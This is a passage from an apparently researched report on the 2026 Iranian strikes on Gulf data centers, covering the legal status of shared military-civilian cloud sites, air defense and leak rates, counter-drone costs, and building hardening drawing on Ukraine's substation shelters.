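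Even under the ICRC's approach, much of what customers lost in March might count for little. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that losing access to a bank account is an inconvenience, which doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. If a hospital's systems failed, that would count if patients' health suffered and the attacker could have foreseen that harm. Lawyers have not settled whether data is itself an object, so the permanent loss of civilian records might not count at all.

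If the army keeps the same data at three sites, destroying one gains the attacker little, and Just Security notes that this makes civilian harm harder to justify. But having backups does not make the building civilian again. Klonowska and Schmitt think a strike on one copy still offers a definite advantage, and UNIDIR also holds that backups should not affect whether a strike meets that requirement.

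Moffet and Travers are much stricter. They think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, and argue that an attack could be indiscriminate even if the sites hosted military work, since a drone cannot pick out the military servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. In its example, a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center is unlawful when the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon. This example supports their argument only when such a weapon is available, and an attacker without one would have a stronger defense than they allow.

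This dispute matters more for future attacks than for those in March. If no military was using or planning to use the Amazon sites, the strikes were illegal under either interpretation. Because the facts about how the sites were used are not public, Klonowska and Schmitt do not conclude whether the strikes were legal.

### Separate facilities for military data

The obvious remedy is to keep military computing out of commercial buildings. Moffet and Travers consider this a legal duty, based on the obligation to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt start from the same obligation but stress that it covers only feasible steps. UNIDIR leaves open whether it requires physically separate buildings.

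Some militaries already have separate facilities. South Korea built a Defense Integrated Data Center for its sensitive documents and plans, and Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained modular data centers that the Pentagon can deploy away from civilian ones. Klonowska and Schmitt also describe a weaker option, which is to share buildings but keep military work away from hospital and banking systems. Gulf states are at most considering separation. Two of Reuters' sources said Emirati officials were thinking of putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains.

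Besides paying for the building, a military that moves to a separate facility has to buy its own spare capacity, and it loses access to a hyperscaler's much larger pool of machines. Israel has defended its use of commercial clouds by saying they offer advanced chips and storage that government data centers could not provide alone. No one has published a price for separating military computing in the Gulf.

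Separation also leaves the military facility more exposed. A building used only by an army is a lawful target, and it serves no banks or hospitals whose losses an attacker might have to consider. It therefore needs better physical protection than the commercial building it replaces.

### International rules and an attacker who ignores them

Brad Smith responded to the strikes by calling for "strong international rules to promote the protection of civilian infrastructure," including data centers, according to Briefly. He also expected the attacks to influence how companies design data centers. His proposal has no published treaty text.

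Smith made a similar appeal in 2017, asking governments for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime (CircleID, 2017). Governments have not adopted one. He also wanted technology companies to become a "neutral digital Switzerland" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). That position is harder to defend now that Microsoft runs cloud regions exclusively for the Pentagon.

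A new agreement could settle open questions such as whether civilian data counts in the proportionality calculation. It would do less for purely civilian data centers, which the law already protects. Governments may also be reluctant to ban attacks on the kinds of targets they have struck themselves. The United States and Israel struck two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to the IRGC, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Noon Post. UNIDIR suggests pursuing voluntary norms, which would be easier to agree on but not binding, through a new UN forum on digital security.

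Both separation and new rules depend on the attacker knowing what a building hosts. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that even cloud providers may not be able to tell, and The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried about this in their work for Israel. One reply is that the law already requires an attacker in doubt to hold fire. Another is to mark protected sites. Microsoft supports a Digital Emblem, described in its *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, but the emblem is meant to identify humanitarian systems online rather than commercial buildings. A company that declared a commercial building free of military data would also still have to convince Iran.

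Iran may attack commercial data centers even if they hold no military data. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, suggested in Asia Times that Iran may have hit the Amazon sites because they were large, fragile and undefended, or to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington. Moving military data out would change neither motive, and Rezaei's recent threats do not depend on military use. The best argument for separation is that it limits the damage whatever the attacker believes, since a strike on a commercial site would no longer interrupt military work, and a strike on a military site would not disrupt the banks. Separation would also deprive Iran of a justification it offered in March, which might increase the diplomatic consequences of another attack.

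CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* instead proposes a US policy of deterring attacks on data as well as on people. A threat of retaliation could work on a government that has no interest in the law, but it would have been less effective in March, when the United States was already bombing Iran.

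## Air defense over data centers

Neither the law nor the threat of retaliation kept Iranian weapons away from the Amazon sites, so Gulf states also have to shoot them down. In June 2026, the top official of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab monarchies, said Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 ballistic missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Yet drones struck two Amazon buildings in the UAE during the war's first three days. Even a very good air defense lets some weapons through, and a single drone can close a data center for months.

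### One engagement

To stop a Shahed-136 flying toward a building on the Emirati coast, defenders first have to detect it. A ground radar detects objects from the echoes of its radio pulses, which travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. A radar on a 10-meter mast can detect a drone at an altitude of 100 meters from about 54 kilometers away at best. The drone covers that distance in about 18 minutes, so most of its hour-long flight across the Gulf may go undetected. A radar aircraft at 9,000 meters could detect the same drone from more than 400 kilometers away. In March, Australia said it would send the UAE one such aircraft, a Boeing E-7 Wedgetail.

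The radar must then track the drone. One echo gives only a position, so the computer needs several to work out the drone's course and speed. Birds, waves and road traffic produce similar echoes, and software that filters out slow objects to keep the display readable may also filter out the drone.

Operators then have to identify the object. Airliners broadcast their identity, and friendly military aircraft answer coded radio queries, but a Shahed does neither. At short range, an infrared camera can confirm the object's shape. Operators can't skip this step, because the Gulf has some of the world's busiest airports and shooting down an airliner by mistake could kill hundreds of people.

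A commander now chooses a weapon based on which launchers are in range, how much ammunition they have and where the drone seems to be going. A drone heading for open sea may not be worth an interceptor (any missile, drone or other projectile fired to destroy an incoming weapon).

An interceptor missile flies toward a predicted meeting point, and its own sensor usually steers it near the end. Some types explode close to the target and spray it with fragments, while others destroy it by hitting it directly. The crew checks whether the target is gone and fires again if there is time. Eighteen minutes is enough time for several attempts at a drone. With a ballistic missile there may be time for only one, so crews often launch two interceptors together.

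Drones and missiles still fall after an interceptor hits them. Wreckage from a Shahed destroyed one kilometer up could land about 700 meters ahead, ignoring air resistance, and the warhead may still be live. On April 5, debris from successful interceptions started several fires at the Borouge petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi. The interceptor can also do damage. Academic researchers whose analysis Reuters examined concluded that an American-operated Patriot missile that had hit a drone in midair was probably involved in a March 9 explosion in Bahrain that injured at least 32 people. Because a data center's chillers and generators stand in the open, defenders need to destroy a drone well before it is overhead.

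### Slow drones and fast missiles

Ballistic missiles are easy to detect but hard to intercept. Infrared satellites can spot the heat of a launch, and the missile's high arc brings it into view of distant radars. But a warhead falling at 1.5 kilometers per second covers the last 20 kilometers in about 13 seconds, so interceptors have to be extremely fast and precise, which makes them expensive.

Drones are harder to find than to shoot down. A machine gun can bring down a Shahed that comes close enough. Cruise missiles can be hard both to find and to shoot down. If one flies at 30 meters and 800 kilometers an hour, the radar on the 10-meter mast detects it from about 36 kilometers away, less than three minutes before it arrives.

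An operator that wants its own warning system needs several kinds of sensor. Ernst reviews the options for American operators in *Drone Threat to Data Centers*. Radar can detect drones that send no signals, but it needs a clear line of sight and careful tuning for each site. Cameras provide visual confirmation but depend on the weather. Microphones are cheap but unreliable in noisy industrial areas, and a data center's own fans and generators are loud. Software can combine data from the sensors and reduce false alarms, at extra cost.

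Ernst would start with receivers for Remote ID, a signal that identifies civilian drones. That is reasonable for American sites where the concern is hobbyists and spies, but an Iranian attack drone does not broadcast Remote ID. A Gulf data center would have to start with its own radar or a feed from the military's radars.

### The layers over the UAE

No single weapon suits all these targets, so the UAE uses several in layers. It had at least six ground-based systems in 2026. The ranges below are rough published figures and vary with the target and missile version.

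| System | Country of origin | Main targets | Approximate reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | United States | Ballistic missiles, high in the atmosphere or above it | 200 km |
| Patriot | United States | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft | Tens of km against ballistic missiles, more against aircraft |
| Barak-8 | Israel and India | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones | 70–100 km |
| KM-SAM | South Korea | Ballistic missiles, aircraft | 20–40 km |
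| Pantsir-S1 | Russia | Drones, cruise missiles, aircraft | 20 km with missiles, 4 km with guns |
| Skyknight | UAE | Drones, cruise missiles, rockets | 10 km |

THAAD can fire first at a ballistic missile, and Patriot and KM-SAM can engage it at a lower altitude if THAAD misses. The shorter-range systems are used mainly against drones and cruise missiles. Fighter jets can also chase slow drones far from their targets. The UAE sent up its Mirage jets against Iranian drones, and Britain flew defensive patrols over the country. Axios reported in April that Israel had also sent an Iron Dome short-range missile system and troops to operate it.

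THAAD and Patriot provide area defense, which covers a wide territory, but against ballistic missiles a Patriot battery can protect only an area some tens of kilometers across. Guns and short-range missiles cover even less ground, so a country has to decide which sites get them. A data center can therefore lie inside the national air defense system and still have nothing nearby that is suited to stopping a low-flying drone.

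### What got through

The leak rate is the share of incoming weapons that air defense fails to stop. To calculate it, one needs to know how many weapons arrived as well as how many the defenders shot down. The Emirati defense ministry published both figures early in the war. On March 2 it gave these totals since February 28:

| Weapon | Detected | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
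| Drones | 689 | 645 | 44 | 6.4% |
| Ballistic missiles | 174 | 161 | 13, all of which fell into the sea | 7.5%, or 0% counting only those that reached land |
| Cruise missiles | 8 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Not calculable |

The drones that hit Amazon's two buildings were presumably among the 44. The ballistic missile rate depends on how many, if any, of the 13 failed in flight or were never aimed at land. In August the ministry reported that two Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at shipping had fallen into the sea (Pavithran, *UAE Defence Ministry*).

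Even the drone figure is uncertain. The true leak rate could be higher, because a drone that no sensor detected is counted only if someone finds where it landed. But some of the 44 may have crashed in the desert without hitting anything. Bellingcat's findings about official accounts of the strikes are another reason for some caution.

Later Emirati totals do not allow the calculation because the ministry gave no number for misses. By March 29 the air defenses had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). There were some misses, including a missile that hit a car in Abu Dhabi on March 16 and killed a Palestinian.

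By May 10 the Emirati totals had reached 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. Most of the increase after the April ceasefire came on May 4, when the air defenses dealt with 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones. Three people suffered moderate injuries, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026), so attacks counted as "dealt with" can still cause harm. The UAE was intercepting missiles and drones again on July 12, according to Pavithran's *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*.

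Bahrain has published interceptions only.

| Date of Bahraini total | Missiles intercepted | Drones intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | 112 | 186 |
| March 15 | 125 | 211 |
| March 28 | 174 | 391 |
| April 6 | 188 | 468 |

These numbers are not enough to calculate a leak rate for Bahrain. It would be wrong to apply the Emirati rate, because Bahrain is smaller and hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, so it has a different mix of targets and defenders. The US military has given a full account of one small attack. It said Iran launched seven missiles at Bahrain on June 6, and that defenders shot down six and the seventh fell short. Seven missiles are too few to predict what share of the next hundred would get through.

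### Twenty drones and one building

A national leak rate of 6 percent sounds low, but it is an average over hundreds of weapons aimed at many places. The risk to one building depends on how many drones an attacker sends at it. Suppose there are 20, and the defenses stop each one with probability 0.95. The chance that they stop all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

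1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

If the defenses stop each drone with probability 0.99, the risk falls to about 18 percent. At the rate in the UAE's March 2 figures, just under 0.94, the risk is about 73 percent. For a 5 percent risk, the defenses could miss only about one drone in 390.

These results assume that the fate of one drone has no effect on the odds for the next. In real attacks the outcomes are linked, because a radar breakdown, for example, may let many drones through together. In an extreme case, the defenses might stop all 20 drones 95 percent of the time and none the other 5 percent. The chance of any hit would then be 5 percent instead of 64, but a failure would mean 20 hits. The average number of hits is one in both cases.

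Limited ammunition can further reduce the chance of stopping an attack. A launcher with 16 missiles ready to fire cannot stop 20 drones on its own, even if every missile hits, unless its crew has time to reload. An attacker can also send cheap drones first to use up the missiles.

The same arithmetic explains the interest in adding a second layer of defense at the site. If area defense stops 95 percent of the drones and a local system stops 80 percent of the rest, only 1 percent get through. For the raid of 20, that reduces the chance of at least one hit from 64 percent to 18 percent. The benefit is smaller if both layers can fail for the same reason, such as a drone flying too low for either radar to detect.

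### Point defense and what it costs

Point defense is short-range protection placed around a single site. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* reports that a counter-drone system for this purpose costs between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and the "low millions," depending on the site's size and importance. The estimate comes from Matt McCrann, a former executive at the counter-drone company DroneShield, and Eben Frankenberg, who runs the radar maker Echodyne.

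A $2 million counter-drone system would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building a 20-megawatt data center. The property company JLL estimated that land, power and construction cost about $12 million per megawatt, excluding the chips, or about $240 million for a data center of that size. John Bekisz of Guidepost told Forbes that advanced security as a whole can reach 5 percent of construction costs, which would be $12 million for the same building.

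The price of a counter-drone system is a poor guide to what it can stop. Many of these systems rely on sensors and jammers, much of which companies developed for small commercial drones. A Shahed, by contrast, weighs around 200 kilograms and follows a route stored on board.

Jamming is probably the easiest point defense to install. A jammer drowns out a drone's satellite navigation signals, while a related technique, spoofing, sends it false ones. Neither stops the engine, and a jammed Shahed's inertial system keeps it roughly on course. Its position error grows with time, so jamming that starts only a kilometer or two from the site may make little difference. Jamming may also send the drone into a neighboring building. It interferes with navigation for nearby aircraft, ships and phones, and has no effect on a missile that steers by its inertial system alone.

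Guns are harder to fool. Modern ones fire shells that release metal pellets in the drone's path. Each burst of fire costs far less than a missile, but the guns reach only about 4 kilometers. A Shahed covers that distance in 78 seconds, and one gun can engage only one target at a time. The systems themselves are expensive. In 2022 the German manufacturer Rheinmetall announced a €182 million order for two of its Skynex gun systems, far above the price range in Forbes. Spent shells and fragments also fall to the ground, which is a problem in a city.

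Interceptor drones are small aircraft that chase a Shahed drone and ram it or explode beside it. In Ukraine they cost a few thousand dollars each, less than the drone they destroy. A site needs radar to direct them and trained crews on duty day and night. Most are only somewhat faster than a Shahed-136, so they have to take off early. They would struggle to catch the jet-powered Shahed-238.

Short-range missiles reach farther than guns and can also stop some cruise missiles. An Iron Dome interceptor costs roughly $50,000, about as much as an expensive Shahed. These missiles need a military crew and a connection to the national air defense network, and launchers can run out of interceptors during a large raid.

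None of these weapons reliably protects against ballistic missiles, so a site would still rely on Patriot or THAAD. This is a practical concern because missile attacks have been reported at the Bahrain site. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* states that cruise missiles struck it some months after the first attack, but gives no date. A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes another missile attack on July 21, for which Iran claimed responsibility on Telegram.

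The July attack is not certain. Amazon declined to comment to CNN, and its September notice refers only to damage in March and April. CNN also misdated the first attack on the site to April 30, the day of an AWS status update. CNN's report mentions satellite images of extensive damage but does not make clear whether they showed new damage. Even so, the report weakens the case that the site escaped further damage after April. If Iran now uses missiles against data centers, a counter-drone system priced in the low millions will not be enough.

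### Interceptors, drones and stocks

A Patriot PAC-3 MSE, the interceptor version designed for ballistic missiles, costs about $4 million, as much as 80 to 200 Shahed-136 drones at the usual estimates. Firing two at a ballistic missile worth $1 million to $2 million costs four to eight times as much as the missile.

These ratios exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they leave out the value of what the weapon would have hit. Spending $4 million to stop a $50,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise disable a $240 million data center. Supply is a more serious limit, because a government can borrow money within days but a manufacturer may need years to build replacement missiles.

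Gulf states do not publish how many interceptors they hold or have fired. If the UAE had fired two Patriots at each of the 551 ballistic missiles it counted by May 10, it would have used about 1,100, nearly twice the roughly 600 PAC-3 MSEs that Lockheed Martin built for all its customers in 2025. The UAE certainly used fewer Patriots than that, because THAAD and KM-SAM also shot down missiles, but those interceptors are scarce too.

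The launchers were under the greatest strain in the first days. Through March 2, the UAE intercepted an average of 54 ballistic missiles and 215 drones a day. Over the next 27 days, it averaged about nine missiles and 47 drones a day. A data center at the bottom of the priority list is most likely to go undefended in the first days, which is when the drones hit Amazon's buildings.

Allies made up part of the shortfall. Australia promised missiles along with its radar aircraft, and Iron Dome gave the UAE another supply of cheaper interceptors. Ukraine also helped defend the UAE. Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with Shaheds since 2022, so Ukrainian crews have more practice against them than anyone else. They track the drones partly with thousands of networked microphones and increasingly destroy them with interceptor drones. Gulf states could afford to protect many more sites this way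 than with Patriots. No Ukrainian crews or equipment have been reported at a Gulf data center.

Air defenses must also survive attacks on themselves. On June 11 Iran said it had attacked Patriot radars and communication antennas at American bases in Bahrain. A battery that loses its radar cannot guide its missiles, so damage to one military site may expose every civilian building the battery was covering.

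### Who may fire

The US ban on private air defense extends to small drones. Ernst explains that only the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice and a few other designated bodies may bring one down, and that the ban covers jamming and spoofing as well as weapons. A proposed federal rule would let operators of critical infrastructure apply for drone flight restrictions over their sites, but it would not let them use force against drones that violate those restrictions.

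Gulf rules on private drone defense are apparently looser. McCrann told Forbes that regulations in the Middle East are more supportive of private companies that want to jam or intercept drones because the threat is more immediate. He did not name a country or a law, and he has sold counter-drone equipment, so he has an interest in a growing market. His remark suggests that a company might get permission to use a jammer, but it doesn't establish that any company may use one without permission.

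The United States sells Patriot and THAAD, which can intercept large missiles, only to governments, so Amazon could not buy a battery for its own use. The national air defense command would also have to control any weapon near a data center, or the weapon's crew might fire at a friendly aircraft.

Military crews at the site also create a legal problem. A missile battery is a military objective by its nature, and an enemy may lawfully attack it even if the data center beside it is purely civilian. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected damage to the data center under the rule of proportionality. An operator that wanted to keep soldiers and military computing away from its customers would also now have soldiers beside its data center. Placing the launchers a few kilometers away reduces this risk but gives up some coverage.

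### Whether data centers get priority

Marks argued in March that a large AI campus deserves the same dedicated missile interceptors and counter-drone systems that Gulf states place around energy and water plants. Marks thought data centers were no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries, and attributed the difference in protection to how governments ranked them. Gulf governments do not publish their lists of defended sites, so the ranking is hard to check.

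The most direct source, Statement's *Middle East*, reports that the Arab monarchies do not classify data centers as strategic facilities, though this might change if the attacks continued. Statement is a news site linked to the Slovak newspaper Štandard. The article dates from the weeks after the April ceasefire and cites no law or official for the claim.

G42 has since called its campus "critical infrastructure" in a reply to Reuters carried by The Straits Times. This is the company's description, not a government designation. But G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the campus may get air defenses whether or not data centers in general are on any list. An American company's ordinary cloud site in Bahrain has no comparable connection.

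Statement is also the only source for the report that Amazon asked the Emirati and Bahraini governments to strengthen its defenses. It says other companies reportedly joined the request, and suggests that air defense systems could supplement or replace guards and fences. The article credits CNBC for its account of how technology companies were protecting their staff, but gives no source for the request, which follows a sentence about unnamed "industry studies." It does not say who approached whom, when, or what Amazon wanted.

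Neither Amazon nor the two governments have publicly confirmed the request. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Forbes after the strikes that the industry was "rethinking" cloud security, but the article does not mention an appeal for air defense. The report is still plausible, because Amazon's repair crews needed the authorities' permission to enter the buildings, so the company probably discussed protection with them as well.

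DroneShield and Echodyne told Forbes that data center operators in the United States and the Middle East had contacted them about equipment because of the attack on Amazon. IronSite, a security company whose customers include Amazon, was starting to test equipment that could "take down" drones. None of the three companies announced an installation in the Gulf.

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed a working jammer, gun or interceptor at any Gulf data center. The closest to a commitment is a report, based on unnamed sources, that the UAE plans to build air defenses into its AI campus. Some sites could already have such equipment, since operators may keep it secret.

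## Strengthening buildings above ground

Hardening means changing a building or its equipment so that a drone or missile that gets past air defenses does less damage. No operator has publicly announced a hardened data center in the Gulf since the March strikes. The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine, where engineers have put concrete around electrical transformers that Russia attacks with missiles and its own version of the Shahed drone.

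### Pressure, fragments and fire

An explosive charge turns into hot gas almost instantly, and the gas drives a shock wave through the air faster than sound. The pressure on a wall peaks and fades within milliseconds. According to the National Research Council's *ISC Security Design Criteria for New Federal Office Buildings* (2003), the wave first shatters windows and presses on the walls and roof. It then enters the building and can push floors upward, opposite to their normal load. Finally, the whole frame shakes as if in a short, violent earthquake.

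The wall facing the explosion takes the most damage because air piles up against it. WBDG, an American guide to building design, puts the pressure there at up to ten times that of the passing blast wave. The explosion also throws out fragments of the weapon and the building, which can puncture pipes and cut cables. Fire can start in fuel, transformer oil or batteries and keep spreading long after the pressure has gone.

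According to the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, air blast is generally the main cause of damage to a structure. It may not be the main cause of damage to a data center's contents, because fire and water can ruin servers in a building that is still standing, as may have happened at one of Amazon's UAE sites.

Designers usually protect buildings against blast pressure with reinforced concrete cast on site. Its weight helps because most of the pressure has gone by the time a heavy wall starts to move. Steel bars near both faces let the wall bend inward and spring back without breaking apart. Thick concrete also stops many fragments. Fire can spread through any open door or cable hole, so designers also divide the interior into sealed sections.

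### Scaled distance

Engineers compare explosions of different sizes by using scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the explosion in meters, and W is the size of the charge in kilograms of TNT equivalent. A lower Z means a higher peak pressure. Two explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak, although the pressure from the larger one lasts longer.

For a drone carrying the equivalent of 50 kilograms of TNT, the top of the usual range for a Shahed-136, Z is 2.7 at 10 meters and 10.9 at 40 meters, since the cube root of 50 is about 3.7. The peak pressure at 40 meters is roughly a tenth of that at 10 meters. The vehicle bomb sizes in the table come from the National Research Council's figures for how much explosive a car or truck can carry.

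| Charge | Distance | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg (drone) | 40 m | 10.9 |
| 450 kg (large car bomb) | 40 m | 5.2 |
| 50 kg (drone) | 10 m | 2.7 |
| 4,500 kg (truck bomb) | 40 m | 2.4 |
| 50 kg (drone) | 1 m | 0.27 |

Moving a fence from 10 meters to 40 meters from the building quadruples Z for a car bomb of any size. It makes no difference for a drone that explodes against the roof, because R is close to zero however much land surrounds the building. Standoff against such a drone can only be created above the roof or around individual machines.

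### Concrete and outer roofs

A thick concrete roof can stop fragments and may keep out a drone. A ballistic missile is much harder to stop because it hits with far more energy, even before its warhead explodes. A 200-kilogram Shahed at cruising speed has about 0.26 megajoules of kinetic energy. A 500-kilogram warhead falling at 1.5 kilometers per second has about 560 megajoules, roughly 2,000 times as much.

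Adding such a roof to an existing data center is difficult because the building's columns and foundations would have to carry it. A slab 30 centimeters thick weighs about 720 kilograms per square meter, or 7,200 tonnes over a roof of 10,000 square meters. WBDG advises including protection early in the design because adding it later usually costs more. Concrete walls around outdoor equipment are easier to add because they can stand on their own foundations.

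A sacrificial outer roof is a separate, expendable layer that makes a weapon explode before it reaches the inner roof. With a gap of 3 meters, a 50-kilogram charge has a scaled distance (Z) of about 0.8 at the inner roof instead of nearly zero. The blast load is still severe, so the inner roof has to be strong too. A heavy missile may go straight through the outer layer, and the first drone to hit it may leave a hole for the next. Builders can add an outer roof to an existing building if there is room for new columns and a way for hot air from the rooftop equipment to escape.

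### Nets, cages and cables

Cooling equipment can't be enclosed in concrete because it has to release heat. Nets, mesh cages and tensioned cables let air through and are probably the easiest protection to add to a working site. JIATF 401's *Guide for Physical Protection* (2026), from the US military's counter-drone task force, recommends netting or cables above power equipment and says that even modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones. That is a much weaker claim than saying they can stop a Shahed.

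Ernst recommends cables over cooling equipment and mesh cages over generators. He argues that a drone exploding 20 feet (6 meters) from a cooling unit has a very different effect from one exploding on it. That is convincing for a small drone carrying a small bomb. For a 50-kilogram charge, the scaled distance Z at 6 meters is only 1.6, and fragments could also hit the chiller's thin metal fins and pipes. A strong cage might still save the next machine in the row.

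### Walls, compartments and fire suppression

Transformers and generators often stand in rows, so fragments or burning oil from one can disable its neighbors. A concrete wall between each pair blocks fragments and much of the heat, but some of the blast passes over the top, and the wall does not protect the unit that is hit. Operators can add these walls where the machines are far enough apart, but the site will keep running after a hit only if the surviving units can carry the load.

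Fire compartments do a similar job indoors. Their walls, floors and doors hold back flames and smoke for a set time, often one or two hours. An explosion can break a compartment open, and a single unsealed cable hole can let smoke into the next hall. Dividing a working server hall is disruptive because cables and air ducts cross it, so compartments are easier to include in a new building. Each compartment also needs its own power cutoff, or firefighters may have to shut off power to the whole building, as they did in the UAE in March.

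Many data centers use pre-action sprinklers, whose pipes stay empty until a detector senses a fire. Water then comes out only where heat has opened a sprinkler head, so the other halls stay dry. Gas systems put out fires without water but need a closed room, so they may fail if an explosion has opened the roof. Operators can often install either system one hall at a time, with a separate valve for each hall in case a blast breaks a pipe. Fire crews may still use hoses, so undamaged halls need drains and watertight barriers.

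### Ukraine's substation shelters

Russia began mass attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. In 2023 the Ukrainian authorities defined three levels of physical protection for substations, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025). A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so they reserved concrete for its large transformers, which are expensive and slow to replace.

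The grid operator Ukrenergo and a government body, the Restoration Agency, built the shelters. The dollar costs below use a rate of about 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The number of Level I sites comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025), and the latest Level II total comes from 24 Kanal's *Россия атаковала более 350 раз энергетику* (2026).

| Level | Construction | Intended to stop | Cost | Progress |
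|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rocks) | Fragments and debris | No separate figure | 90 facilities by September 2025 |
| II | Concrete shelter around a transformer | Attack drones and missile fragments | About $3 million per transformer at Ukrenergo, $5–12 million at the Restoration Agency | 235 transformers by October 2026 |
| III | Massive permanent structure | Direct hits by some missiles | About $106 million per contract | None finished by October 2025 |

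Contracting probably explains more of the gap in Level II prices than engineering does. A Ukrainian parliamentary commission found that Ukrenergo paid roughly market prices and the Restoration Agency three to four times as much. The commission's chairman wanted law enforcement to investigate. Work on Level III stopped at most sites in 2024 because it was so expensive and foreign donors were unwilling to pay for it everywhere before anyone had tested it.

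Level II shelters have done well against drones. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament in January 2026 that some had survived up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Shmyhal has an interest in the program's success, but the commission, led by an opposition politician, also judged it effective. By October 2025 the commission knew of only one missile that had broken through a finished Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. Russia destroyed several more transformers where the shelters were unfinished.

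The results against ballistic missiles are less clear. Experts quoted in Dunina's *Иллюзия защиты* (2026) said that Level II does not protect equipment from them. According to ZN.ua's *Допомагає навіть після прильоту балістики*, Shmyhal said in August that the new protection helps even after a ballistic hit, because repairs take a week instead of months. Both can be right, since a shelter may fail to keep a missile out but still confine the damage. In October Shmyhal reported only one case of damage to equipment inside a Level II shelter in six months. He added that shelters with a rigid screen, which sets off the weapon early as a sacrificial roof does, had worked especially well and were now the main approach.

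That low count partly reflects Russia's choice of targets. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said in *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that Russia has stopped trying to break the concrete and now sends jet-powered Shaheds against transformers protected only by sandbags and gabions. Between September and late October, Russia hit more than 800 pieces of energy equipment and destroyed about 350, according to LB.ua's *Шмигаль* (2026). If a Gulf operator armored only its transformers, the next attack might likewise target its chillers.

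Ukraine's progress is also hard to measure. Nahorniak said that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers were in concrete, but the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* put the share at over half by the end of 2025, at a cost of about $300 million. Shmyhal's total of 235 may include other companies' transformers. Dunina (2026) reported in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* that builders in the Kyiv region had not finished any of 26 planned shelters by mid-November. Estonia nonetheless moved to shield its grid with concrete in March after a drone hit a power plant, according to Aris (2026) in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*.

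Ukrenergo's shelters cost on average about as much as a Patriot missile, which Shmyhal put at about $3 million, and the Restoration Agency's cost more. His claim that a shelter is cheaper than a missile therefore holds only for some shelters. But a shelter may survive many attacks, unlike a missile, which can be used only once. According to the International Energy Agency, air defense and physical protection together repelled some recent attacks.

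### From substations to data centers

The Ukrainian design should work best for a data center's own transformers and switchgear. Ukraine's program for small regional substations, where most contracts came to about $1.5 million, is a better price guide than the big Ukrenergo shelters. That would be less than 1 percent of the cost of a $240 million, 20-megawatt data center, though Gulf prices could be very different.

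Chillers are harder to shelter than transformers because they must release far more heat. A transformer supplying a data center with 20 megawatts turns about 100 kilowatts into heat, which modest vents can remove from a concrete shelter. The data center's cooling plant has to remove nearly all 20 megawatts, so its shelter needs large openings that can let in blast pressure and fragments.

Ukrenergo also learned that protecting transformers was not enough. It has started building what it calls "Level II-plus" protection, which covers a substation's main control equipment as well. A data center has more shared equipment of this kind, including fiber connections and the cooling system's pumps and pipes, and damage to any of it can stop undamaged servers.

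### What operators have said and what hardening costs

Microsoft's Brad Smith predicted that the attacks would influence the design and construction of data centers, but added that the result "may not be the same everywhere," according to Briefly. Microsoft has data centers in the UAE, Qatar and Israel and plans to open others in Saudi Arabia. Smith's remark suggests that Microsoft might pay for stronger buildings in these countries without changing its designs worldwide, but it does not commit the company to any particular measure.

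Outside observers have been more specific than the buildings' owners. Within days of the strikes, Patel predicted in *Iranian Attacks on GCC Data Centers* that new Gulf data centers would need blast shielding or might have to move underground. Bisnow reported growing support for extreme measures at the highest-risk hyperscale sites, but noted that the value of a bunker-like design depends on a site's location and what it computes. The closest thing to a plan in the Gulf is the expected redesign of Stargate UAE, but Reuters' unnamed sources did not mention a stronger roof or walls.

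No one has published a price for hardening a whole Gulf data center against drones, and the prices that have been published mostly cover protection against people and vehicles. Collin Sloan of IronSite told Forbes that fences, gatehouses, vehicle barriers and related work can cost $5 million to $20 million, even at smaller facilities. For the 20-megawatt example, that is 2 to 8 percent of the construction cost. Eight percent is well above John Bekisz's ceiling of 5 percent, so the two men may have had different kinds of sites in mind.

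### Whether limiting the damage is enough

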